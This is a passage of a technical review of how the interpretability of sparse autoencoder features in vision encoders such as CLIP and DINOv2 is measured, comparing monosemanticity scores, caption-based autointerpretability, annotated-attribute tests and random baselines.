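| 23 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The best features score far higher than the average ones. At layer 11, the widest dictionary contains a feature with a perfect score, while its average feature scores 0.03. Features become more coherent in the later layers, which is visible in the average scores but not in the best ones. CLIP-Scope found the same trend with its sorting test.

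The highest score is a weak summary of a dictionary because it tends to grow with the number of features, even if their quality stays the same. Suppose one feature in 10,000 scores above 0.95 by luck. A dictionary of 1,024 features then has about a 10% chance of containing such a feature, while a dictionary of 65,536 features almost certainly contains one.

Wide dictionaries have a second advantage in this comparison. With 65,536 features and 20 active per image, the average feature fires on only 15 of the 50,000 test images, and many must fire on fewer. A feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs would score 1.00. The lowest scores also become more extreme as the dictionary grows, which suggests that chance plays a role. For the output vector, the worst feature scores 0.01 at an expansion factor of 1 and −0.12 at 64.

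Typical scores rise up to an expansion factor of about 4 and then fall. Pach and colleagues point out that the number of features above any given score still increases, because the dictionary grows faster than the share of high-scoring features shrinks. A wide dictionary is therefore better for finding a clean feature for one concept, but worse for reading off all the active features of an image, because more of them will be hard to interpret.

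The Matryoshka scheme helps most in narrow dictionaries. At an expansion factor of 1, the best feature scores 0.57 to 0.73 with plain BatchTopK and 0.82 to 0.86 with Matryoshka, though R² is two to three points lower with Matryoshka. By an expansion factor of 64, the best feature scores 1.00 at every layer with either method.

Pach and colleagues also trained Matryoshka dictionaries for the last layers of SigLIP and two newer encoders, WebSSL and AIMv2. At an expansion factor of 4, the best features score between 0.85 and 0.92, so the result is not specific to CLIP, though these scores again cover only the best features.

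### Sparsity against reconstruction

The number of active features has a larger effect on typical scores than the width. For the output vector of CLIP, Pach and colleagues report:

| K | R² | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The appendix gives the expansion factor of these dictionaries as 16, but the numbers for K = 20 match those for an expansion factor of 1 elsewhere in the paper.

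With K = 1, an SAE uses about one feature per image, so it does little more than sort images into groups. Images in the same group look alike, so this SAE has the highest average score, even though it captures less than a third of the variance. The score is therefore only meaningful alongside an R², and Pach and colleagues chose K = 20 as a compromise between the two.

### Why every neuron scores 0.01

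CLIP's own neurons score 0.01 at every layer, with hardly any variation between them. At layer 22, for example, the average is 0.0135 with a standard deviation of 0.0003. Pach and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons respond to many unrelated things, but a neuron with a clear meaning would probably score about as low.

The rescaling step affects SAE features and neurons differently. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so those images drop out of the average. A neuron's activations can be positive or negative, and only the image with the lowest activation gets a weight of zero. An ordinary image gets a weight near the middle of the range, perhaps around 0.5, so it still counts toward the average.

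For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 on the 1% of images that show parrots and 0.5 on everything else. Pairs of parrot images then make up only 0.04% of the total weight. If two parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 and any other pair 0.01, the score is 0.0103, barely above the 0.01 it would be without the parrots. A person would still call the neuron monosemantic, because all its top images would show parrots.

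The neurons' score is thus close to the average similarity of two random images. Pach and colleagues' results also support this when they compare the images with CLIP ViT-B instead of DINOv2. The neurons of CLIP ViT-L and SigLIP then both average 0.48 at every layer they tested.

One of the main results is that about 90% of the SAE features score higher than the neurons, even with an expansion factor of 1. If the neurons' score is the level for random images, then those features respond to images that are more alike than random ones. That is a real but modest achievement, and it doesn't establish that the features are clearer than the neurons. A fairer test would keep only each neuron's strongest activations and set the rest to zero before computing the score. Even then, residual stream neurons would be a weak baseline.

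### Narrow features score higher than broad ones

The score measures whether the judging encoder represents images similarly, which is not quite the same as whether they share one concept. A feature for stripes has a single meaning but would get a low score because its images have little else in common. CLIP's accident feature would probably also score badly with DINOv2 as the judging encoder, because its images share a concept but look different.

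An experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, shows how much the score depends on a concept's breadth. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka dictionary of 1,536 features, with nested groups sized to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the dataset. For each feature, they took the 16 images that activated it most and measured how closely related the species were by the average depth of their lowest common ancestor in the tree of life. A greater depth means closer relatives.

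| Group | Average depth | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3 features) | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2 (up to 16) | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 3 (up to 69) | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 4 (up to 359) | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 5 (up to 1,536) | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The Matryoshka scheme is designed to put more specific features in later groups, and it does, apart from a dip in the second group. The average score rises with specificity. A feature for all birds could be as useful as one for owls, but it would score lower.

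The score also doesn't account for the images a feature misses. In the four-image example, a feature that fired only on close-ups of koalas would score at least as well as one that fired on every koala. Feature splitting and feature absorption both produce narrower features, so they can raise the score.

Pach and colleagues checked for duplicate features by comparing the top 16 images of every pair in a dictionary of 12,288 features. Only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs had any image in common, and only 20 pairs overlapped strongly. This rules out large numbers of duplicates, but not splitting. ImageNet has up to 1,300 training pictures per class, so ten features could each respond to different koala pictures without sharing any top images.

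Most of these results are for vectors that describe the whole image, which suits a score that compares whole images. For encoders without a CLS token, such as SigLIP, Pach and colleagues used two random patch tokens per image. A feature trained on patch tokens may respond to a wheel in the corner of a street scene, but the judging encoder's vector for that picture will mostly reflect the rest of the street.

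### How much depends on the judging encoder

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, object that the score depends too much on which encoder compares the images. Some encoders produce image vectors that all point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. On Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the average similarity of two images is 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (a model that connects an image encoder to a language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

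They then scored the same dictionaries with each of the three encoders. CLIP gave the highest scores, BLIP2 the second highest and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever model the dictionary was trained on. A score of 0.5 would be excellent with DINOv3 but worse than random with CLIP. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same judging encoder and test images.

The objection is less serious for comparisons within the work of Pach and colleagues, because they used DINOv2 to score every dictionary in their main results. The order of the features also seems to stay similar when the encoder changes. In the user study, CLIP ViT-B agreed with the raters about as often as DINOv2 did, with a difference of at most six percentage points in any group of questions.

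A simple correction would remove part of the difference between the two encoders' scores. It subtracts the score for random images and divides by 1 minus that score, so that 0 means no better than random and 1 means identical images. For the Matryoshka dictionary on CLIP's output vector with an expansion factor of 4, the average score is 0.62 with CLIP and 0.23 with DINOv2. With the neurons' scores as the random level, the corrected scores are 0.27 and 0.22. At layer 11, though, they are 0.13 and 0.04. So middle-layer features still score higher with CLIP than with DINOv2, and a difference in scale can't explain that. The two encoders may differ in which images they represent as similar.

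### A score from the dictionary alone

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no second encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS). Its name refers to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two objects in terms of the properties they share and the ones they don't. The properties here are the SAE's own features. A feature counts as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training images, and $B_n$ is the set of features active on image n. For two images, the similarity is

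$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|},$$

the number of active features they share divided by the number active on at least one of them. The TMS of a feature is the average of this ratio over pairs of images on which the feature is active, using a random sample of up to 1,000 pairs.

Suppose a koala feature fires on two pictures. The active features are koala, fur, tree and green in the first, and koala, fur, tree and sky in the second. The pictures share three of their five distinct features, so their similarity is 0.6. Suppose the koala feature also fires on a picture of a rug, where the active features are koala, fur, indoors and red. The rug picture shares only two of six distinct features with the first picture, so their similarity is 0.33. This lowers the koala feature's score, as it should, because the feature fires on more than koalas.

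The reasoning is that a feature with one meaning tends to occur in similar surroundings. For instance, a feature for bird wings should often be active together with features for beaks and feathers. But TMS, like MS, can give a low score to a feature that has one meaning. A stripes feature would score badly on both because zebras and shirts otherwise activate different features.

Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 dictionaries for each of DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, with K set to 10, 32 or 64. They measured the rank correlation between TMS and MS across each dictionary's features, computing MS with the encoder the dictionary was trained on. The correlation was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 DINOv3 dictionaries, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. One DINOv3 feature fires on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Its MS is about 0.3 but its TMS is only 0.05, which better fits its lack of a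 clear meaning.

They also tested whether either score predicts the effect of removing features. They trained a linear classifier on each dictionary's features, set the N most important features for a class to zero and measured how much the accuracy on that class dropped. The table shows the correlation between a dictionary's average score and this drop across the 18 dictionaries.

| Encoder | Features removed | TMS | MS |
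|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| | 32 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| | 32 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| | 32 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

TMS predicts the drop better for CLIP, where anisotropy distorts MS most, though neither correlation is significant once 32 features are removed. MS predicts it slightly better for DINOv3, and also better for BLIP2 unless many features are removed. So TMS is an alternative to MS with an advantage for some encoders, not a replacement.

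Both sets of correlations may largely reflect the choice of K. Dictionaries with a small K tend to have higher scores, and they also concentrate the information about a class in few features, so removing one of those features does more damage. Part of the difference in TMS is arithmetic. If two images share only the feature in question, their similarity is 1/19 (0.05) when each has 10 active features and 1/127 (0.008) when each has 64. Comparing dictionaries with the same K would separate the two effects but leave only six dictionaries per encoder.

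## Image features and language-model features compared

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced an automated test of how well words can describe a language-model feature. A language model writes an explanation of the feature from examples, and then a language model uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature fires on new text. The feature's autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to images, so dictionaries for images and for text can now get the same kind of score.

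### Predicting a feature from captions

The test needs text, so Chiaburu and colleagues divide each picture into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA write a short caption of the textures, shapes and colours in each cell. They train the SAE on patch tokens, average each feature's activation over the patches in each cell and convert the averages to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

For each feature, they then take the ten images with the highest average activation. Gemma, an open language model from Google, receives the captions and activations of five of them and names the common concept in one sentence. In a new prompt, Gemma sees this sentence and the captions of ten other pictures, the remaining five top images and five random ones. It has to predict the activation of all 160 cells. If $p_c$ is the prediction for cell c and $t_c$ the true value, the score is the Pearson correlation

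$$\frac{\sum_c (p_c-\bar p)(t_c-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_c (p_c-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c (t_c-\bar t)^2}},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions (up to a change of scale) and around 0 for guesses.

Gemma's explanation for one feature from a dictionary for bird photographs was that it responds to green vegetation, such as leaves and grass. For several cells with a true value of 5, Gemma predicted 8 or 9, which does not lower the score because a correlation ignores scale. It predicted 0 for cells with true values of 1 or 2. The score was 0.76. But one of the cells Gemma saw before writing its explanation showed a blue and white sky and had an activation of 6, higher than a cell full of grass. An explanation can therefore score high and still leave out something the feature responds to, in this case the sky.

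### The survey

Chiaburu and colleagues checked the method by surveying 21 people, then excluded five who gave vague explanations or none. The survey covered two features from a matching pursuit SAE, one for tree branches and one for water. The remaining 16 participants did the same two tasks as Gemma, but saw the images instead of captions and used a scale from 0 to 2.

Six of the 20 features were inactive in all ten of their test pictures, so a correlation is undefined for them. For each of the other 14, Chiaburu and colleagues computed how well Gemma and the participants predicted the feature's activation in each picture. Gemma's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from close to zero to very strong.

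Gemma predicted the activations better than the average participant, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. This is a good sign for using captions, but branches and water are easy to name and caption, and both features were among the most active in their dictionary. The survey can't show whether the score matches people's judgments of messy features, where a score is most needed. The user study by Pach and colleagues, with 1,000 pairs of units, is much stronger evidence for their score than these 14 pictures are for this one.

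### Scores by type of dictionary

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 dictionaries of 12,288 features each, one for each combination of three SAE types, three encoders and three image sets. The encoders were DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT trained on labelled images. The study did not include CLIP. The image sets were 5,794 photographs of birds, 4,572 pictures from Caltech101, and about 200 pictures from each of 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the range of average scores across the three image sets.

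| SAE type | Features active per patch | DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 (50%) | 0.20–0.35 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.25–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 (20%) | 0.06–0.16 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 (0.8%) | 0.35–0.43 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.28–0.32 |

Shuffling the captions of one dictionary lowered the score from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma's predictions depend on what the captions describe. A stricter control would give Gemma the explanation of a different feature. In bird photographs, many features may be stronger on the bird than on the background, and almost any explanation that mentions feathers would then predict them fairly well.

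The second column of the table shows a bigger problem. A DINOv2 patch token here has 384 numbers, but the ReLU dictionary describes it with about 6,100 active features, which is hardly sparse. The L1 penalty was very small (0.00001). The encoder also applies batch normalisation, which centres each feature's input, so about half the values probably end up above zero whatever the feature means.

Training may have barely changed the directions in the ReLU dictionaries. The largest overlap between any two directions is 0.3146 in all three DINOv2 dictionaries and 0.2111 in all six dictionaries for the other two encoders, even though those two encoders learned from different data. For 12,288 random directions, the expected values are about 0.29 and 0.21. The dictionaries' R² of 0.93 to 0.99 doesn't rule out nearly unchanged directions, because even random directions can reconstruct an activation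 well when thousands of features are active.

If the directions are nearly random, the ReLU scores mostly measure how interpretable the encoder's own activations are. Consistent with this, the ReLU features score only 0.35 on bird photographs, compared with 0.28 for the coordinates of DINOv2's final layer. The matching pursuit dictionaries are a better test of SAEs and also have the highest scores for DINOv2 and the ViT.

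### Comparing the scores with text and proteins

Chiaburu and colleagues compare their results with scores of about 0.15 for text and 0.66 for a protein language model. They conclude that image features compare favourably with text features. But the text score comes from one layer of one small model, and a different study of text gives a very different score.

| Activations | Explainer | Average score |
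|---|---|---|
| Text, Pythia-70M, last layer | GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for the predictions | about 0.15 |
| Text, Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemini Flash | 0.57–0.71 |
| Images, three encoders, last layer | Gemma | 0.02–0.43 |
| Proteins, ESM2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 0.66 |

The first row is from Cunningham and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In that paper, SAE features had the smallest advantage in the last layer over alternatives such as single coordinates. The paper also lists the first five features of layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, and their scores average 0.31. The second row is from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). That paper used a newer explainer, a larger model and a different type of SAE, so we can't tell which of these caused the difference. But the two text results are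 further apart than the image and text results that Chiaburu and colleagues compare.

The choice of explainer alone can have a large effect on the score. On the same ReLU dictionary, the score was 0.20 with the smallest version of Gemma 4, 0.35 with the 12-billion-parameter version, and 0.33 with the 26-billion version, so a larger explainer does not always help.

The studies also score different units. For text, the unit is a token, often a whole word, and the explainer is given the text itself. For images, the unit is a cell that averages many patches, and Gemma is given a caption that may omit whatever made the feature fire. A low score for an image feature could therefore come from the SAE, the captions or the explainer.

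The studies also differ in which features they score. Chiaburu and colleagues scored the 200 features with the highest average activation over all images. This ranking favors features that fire often, so it would rarely include a feature for one of the 200 bird species. For text, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features and skipped those that fired in fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, a threshold that allows much rarer features.

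### Why the quality measures disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues computed six other measures for each dictionary and checked whether they agree. The six are sparsity, R², coherence (the largest overlap between two directions), the MonoSemanticity score (how alike a feature's activating images are), the OOD score (high when the directions are far from any real activation) and connectivity (the share of feature pairs that are ever active in the same image).

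Of the 21 pairs of measures, only three correlated more strongly than 0.6, and only one of those had the expected sign. For example, under the linear representation hypothesis, sparse codes should go together with nearly perpendicular directions, but the sparser dictionaries had higher coherence. The autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any other measure. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to judge a vision SAE.

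That advice is sensible, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how they computed the measures. Connectivity was at its maximum of 1 in 23 of the 27 dictionaries, so it could hardly correlate with anything. Coherence depends only on the closest pair of directions among 75 million pairs, so one duplicate makes it 1. The unexpected link between sparsity and coherence may come from the nine ReLU dictionaries, which combine dense codes with directions that look random.

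The MonoSemanticity scores are at most 0.106, which Chiaburu and colleagues contrast with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the work of Pach and colleagues. But Chiaburu and colleagues used the early preprint's formula, which averages over all image pairs, so a score mostly depends on how often a feature fires. A perfect detector for one of the 200 bird species would be active on 0.5% of the pictures, and therefore on both pictures in about 0.0025% of the pairs, so it could score at most about 0.00002. In all nine combinations of encoder and image set, the ReLU dictionary scores highest, TopK second and matching pursuit lowest, which is also their order by number of active features.

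Chiaburu and colleagues also varied the encoder that compared the images, using the ViT to score DINOv2 features, SigLIP to score ViT features and DINOv2 to score SigLIP features. Filus and Pokuciński showed that encoders differ greatly in how similar they consider two random images. This could explain why the ViT dictionaries have the highest MonoSemanticity scores and the SigLIP ones the lowest. Across the nine ReLU dictionaries, MonoSemanticity and autointerpretability scores are negatively correlated (about −0.65), but the change of encoder may account for much of this.

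The experiment therefore doesn't show that a correctly computed MonoSemanticity score would disagree with the autointerpretability score. A simple test would be to compute both scores for individual features of one dictionary, using one judging encoder. It would be better still to score features with known meanings, which benchmarks with annotated attributes make possible.

### How many features a patch needs

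Joseph and colleagues compared sparsity and found that a CLIP patch token activates 300 to 700 features, while a token in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, activates 20 to 50. By these figures CLIP activates 6 to 35 times as many features, although the paper gives the ratio as 3 to 14. They suggest that vision and language models process information in fundamentally different ways.

The number of active features is partly a choice, because it depends on the L1 penalty. Joseph and colleagues trained CLIP dictionaries with several penalties and the same width, on the MLP outputs of the first layers:

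| Layer | Features per token, penalty 0.0001 | Explained variance | Features per token, penalty 0.00001 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 89% | 598 | 99% |
| 1 | 250 | 82% | 1,479 | 98% |
| 2 | 294 | 82% | 1,939 | 98% |
| 5 | 368 | 77% | 1,841 | 98% |

Changing the penalty by a factor of ten changes the number of features by a factor of five to ten, about as large as the gap between CLIP and GPT-2. At layer 0, the stronger penalty brings CLIP's count close to GPT-2's range.

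The GPT-2 numbers come from dictionaries that someone else trained with different settings. Even an identical penalty would not have made the comparison fair, because its effect depends on the size of the activations. Suppose one model's activations are c times as large as another's. The squared error in the SAE's loss then grows by c², but the L1 term grows only by c:

$$c^2\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda c\,\|\varphi(v)\|_1 = c^2\Big(\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\,\|\varphi(v)\|_1\Big).$$

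If one model's activations are c times larger than another's, the same sparsity penalty λ acts on it like a penalty of λ/c, so more of its features stay on. This may also explain part of the variation within CLIP, where Joseph and colleagues attribute the wide spread in the number of active features to patch tokens with unusually long vectors.

Other vision dictionaries use far fewer features per token, so vision does not require hundreds. PatchSAE uses 149, CLIP-Scope uses 32, and Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 uses eight.

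There may be no correct number of features. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty for autoencoders trained on a language model, reconstruction accuracy changed smoothly with sparsity, with no bend to suggest a particular number. They see this as some evidence that there isn't one right way to split activations into features.

Dictionary width probably matters less than the sparsity penalty, but the evidence is limited. Joseph and colleagues used only one width. Fry's average hardly changed when he made his dictionary four times smaller, but he used the CLS token, and patch tokens might behave differently.

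Some of the difference may still be real. In the table, matching GPT-2's 20 to 50 features at layers 1 to 5 would require raising the penalty, and the dictionaries already miss about a fifth of the variance. A 32 × 32 pixel patch can also contain several objects, colours and textures, whereas a text token is usually a word or part of one. The best evidence comes from comparisons within one dictionary, where the penalty and width are the same for every token. At layer 5, with the stronger penalty, the CLS token activated 31 features and the average token 368. The number of active features therefore depends on what a token represents, but we can't tell from this how much of the gap with GPT-2 comes from vision.

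### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison of sparsity would use the same type of SAE for the image model and the language model, with the same expansion factor and with activations rescaled to the same average size. It would then compare the number of active features at several matched levels of explained variance. It should include vision transformers with several patch sizes, because a ViT-B/16 patch covers a quarter of the area of a ViT-B/32 patch and might need fewer features.

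GPT-2 predicts the next word, while CLIP matches pictures to captions, so a difference between their features could come from the training task. CLIP's text encoder would be a better comparison for its image encoder, since both learned the same task from the same image-text pairs.

Comparing the interpretability of image features and language-model features requires the same explainer for both and a random sample of each, including rare features. The comparison also needs baselines, such as random directions and the model's own coordinates, because a score of 0.35 means little if random directions get 0.30. Dictionary widths should also match. Language-model dictionaries typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), more than the 12,288 that Chiaburu and colleagues used.

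Captions are harder to deal with because they affect only the image side. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that newer models could look at the images directly. Another option is to avoid written explanations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) offers two such tests for language models, including intruder detection, in which the judge finds the example that doesn't belong. This works much the same way for images and text, and it resembles the sorting test that Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal used for CLIP-Scope.

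Researchers should also repeat the scoring with different examples. When van der Ben and colleagues scored the same text features several times, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in scores on Pythia-160M, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten best features in one run overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Average scores were more stable, so comparing averages for images and text could still be meaningful, but a list of the most interpretable features might not be.

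They recommend reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between features, and treating scores as unreliable when it is below 0.5. For the random choice of examples, it was about zero on both of their language models. Chiaburu and colleagues score each image feature on only ten pictures, five of them random, so their scores for individual features could be just as unstable.

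## Testing features against annotated birds and scenes

The MonoSemanticity score and the autointerpretability score both use another neural network to assess what a feature means. Klotz and colleagues use existing human labels on images instead. For each labelled concept, they search a dictionary for features that fire on the right images, then edit the concept into or out of a picture and check whether those features respond. This outside standard is useful because Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the usual measures barely agree with one another.

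The labels come from two public collections. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern. COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries on the last-layer CLS tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and of the smallest DINOv2 model, ViT-S/14. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features. All except JumpReLU kept 32 features active, the average number of attributes on a bird photograph.

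### Groups of features for one concept

Because of feature splitting, a concept may have no single matching feature. If a dictionary has one feature for narrow belly stripes and another for broad ones, neither matches the attribute "striped belly" well, although together they cover it. Klotz and colleagues therefore build a small group of features for each attribute.

They reduce each feature to on or off for every image and compare it with the attribute's yes-or-no labels. The F score combines precision P (the share of the feature's images that have the attribute) with recall R (the share of images with the attribute on which the feature fires):

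$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

With β = 1, this is the F1 score. A smaller β puts more weight on precision. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 because other features in the group can detect the images that one feature misses but can't remove its false positives.

Their procedure adapts matching pursuit to on-or-off data. It picks the feature with the highest F0.5 score, removes the images that this feature covers, and repeats the process on the remaining images. The selected features form a group, which counts as on if any of its members is on. The procedure stops when a new feature no longer raises the group's F1 score, or when the group reaches a size limit, normally three.

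Suppose a small collection has eight bird photographs, and the first four birds have a striped belly:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label "striped belly" | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Feature A (stripes anywhere) | on | on | on | on | on | on | on | off |
| Feature B (narrow belly stripes) | on | on | off | off | off | off | off | off |
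| Feature C (broad belly stripes) | off | off | on | off | off | off | off | off |

The best single feature by F1 is A, with 0.73. It finds all four striped bellies but also fires on three birds with stripes elsewhere. The group procedure starts with B, whose F0.5 score is 0.83, compared with 0.63 for A and C. On the remaining images, 3 and 4, C scores 0.83 and A only 0.33, so the procedure adds C, which raises the group's F1 from 0.67 to 0.86. Only A fires on image 4, the last one left. Adding A would bring in its three false alarms and lower the group's F1 to 0.73, so the procedure stops with B and C.

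With β = 1, the procedure would pick A first, leaving no images to explain, and end at 0.73. Klotz and colleagues saw the same pattern on real data, where β = 1 starts well but stops improving early.

Their printed formula for the final score mistakenly requires all features in the group to be active. B and C never fire together, so their group would score 0 under this formula. The procedure and the later editing test both require only one active feature.

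This "any member" rule can repair a concept that the SAE has split into narrower kinds, but not one that the SAE represents as a combination of features. In one of their examples, a dictionary has one feature for stripes and one for the belly region. Detecting a striped belly then requires both features at once, and a group that fires on either would include every striped wing. This may be why the group for "orange upperparts" mostly retrieved birds with orange underparts.

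### Correcting for lucky matches

Some agreement with the labels comes from chance. For an attribute that 10% of the images have, a feature that fires on every image has an F1 of 0.18. Larger dictionaries also produce more chance matches, and Klotz and colleagues confirmed that the scores of an untrained SAE rise steadily as its dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 features. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

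After this correction, groups matched the labels better than single features for all four SAE types. Selecting features stepwise also worked better than taking the ten with the best individual scores. For a Matryoshka dictionary on COCO, the stepwise procedure gave 0.34 with 256 features and 0.40 with 2,048, compared with 0.08 and 0.16 for the ten best individual features. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features on a TopK dictionary for birds, half of the attributes needed five or fewer.

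### Changing one thing in a picture

A feature can match a label without representing the concept. In one TopK dictionary, the top four images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one had no ball. Telling a ball feature from a tennis feature requires images of the same scene with and without the ball.

Klotz and colleagues created such pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can also edit pictures. For the bird set, synCUB, they gave the generator a photograph and a second picture showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast, and instructed it to change only that attribute. For the scene set, synCOCO, the generator removed every instance of one kind of object. They did not add objects to scenes because that could produce implausible pictures, such as a car in a dining room.

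| Set | Edit | Pairs generated | Pairs kept | Concepts edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synCUB | swaps one attribute for another | 3,063 | 2,933 | 43 |
| synCOCO | removes one kind of object | 9,000 | 2,534 | 79 |

Let g(x) be 1 if the group for a concept is on for image x and 0 if it is off. For an original x and its edited version x̂, the response is

$$\delta = g(\hat x)-g(x),$$

which is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The perturbation score, which Klotz and colleagues call TAPAScore, is the average response for added attributes minus the average response for removed ones.

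Suppose ten edits each turn a solid belly into a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in six of the ten pairs and off in one, for an average change of 0.5. The "solid" group switches off in four pairs and never switches on, for an average change of −0.4. The score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. A perfect dictionary would score 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, whose edits are all removals.

### Which measures can tell a trained SAE from an untrained one

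A measure of interpretability should drop when the dictionary has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared trained CLIP dictionaries with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations:

| Measure | Result without training |
|---|---|
| Matching score | drops clearly on both collections |
| Perturbation score | drops to nearly zero on both |
| MonoSemanticity score | changes little on either |
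| FMS, which predicts labelled attributes from features | changes little on birds, drops on scenes |
| CKNNA, which checks whether similar images stay neighbours | drops for random activations but is higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

The CKNNA result is unsurprising because random projections tend to preserve distances. An untrained SAE can therefore keep similar images close together without having any meaningful features.

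The result for the MonoSemanticity score is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all features, though they acknowledge that it was not designed to rate a whole dictionary. In their smallest dictionaries, 32 of 128 features are active at a time, so the average feature fires on a quarter of all images, and a set that broad is unlikely to look coherent. The score may still identify the clearest features within one dictionary.

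### The same doubt about language models

An untrained SAE is a weak baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) designed stronger ones for language models by training most of an SAE while holding one part at or near random values. One baseline has frozen random decoder directions, and another has a frozen random encoder. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

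The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept from one feature, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping features changes one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
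| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On an autointerpretability test, a baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so current tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

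The gaps are small, but "match" is too strong. Their headline figures take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline in the table equals the trained SAE on both probing and editing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting point, the similarity to a perpendicular direction can be at most 0.31. Under that limit, probing fell to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. Both scores are still close to the trained SAE's, so the main concern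 remains.

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some active far more often than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were among the most common. A bird dictionary could likewise miss rare attributes. For instance, the group that Klotz and colleagues matched to "purple underparts" had no purple bird among its top four images.

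Korznikov and colleagues also examined CLIP, using the dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues at layers 3, 5, 7 and 9. They compared the images that activate rare features in these dictionaries with those that activate features of an SAE with random weights. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many at layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous. The comparison was only visual, and nobody seems to have tried the partly trained baselines on the bird and scene tests.

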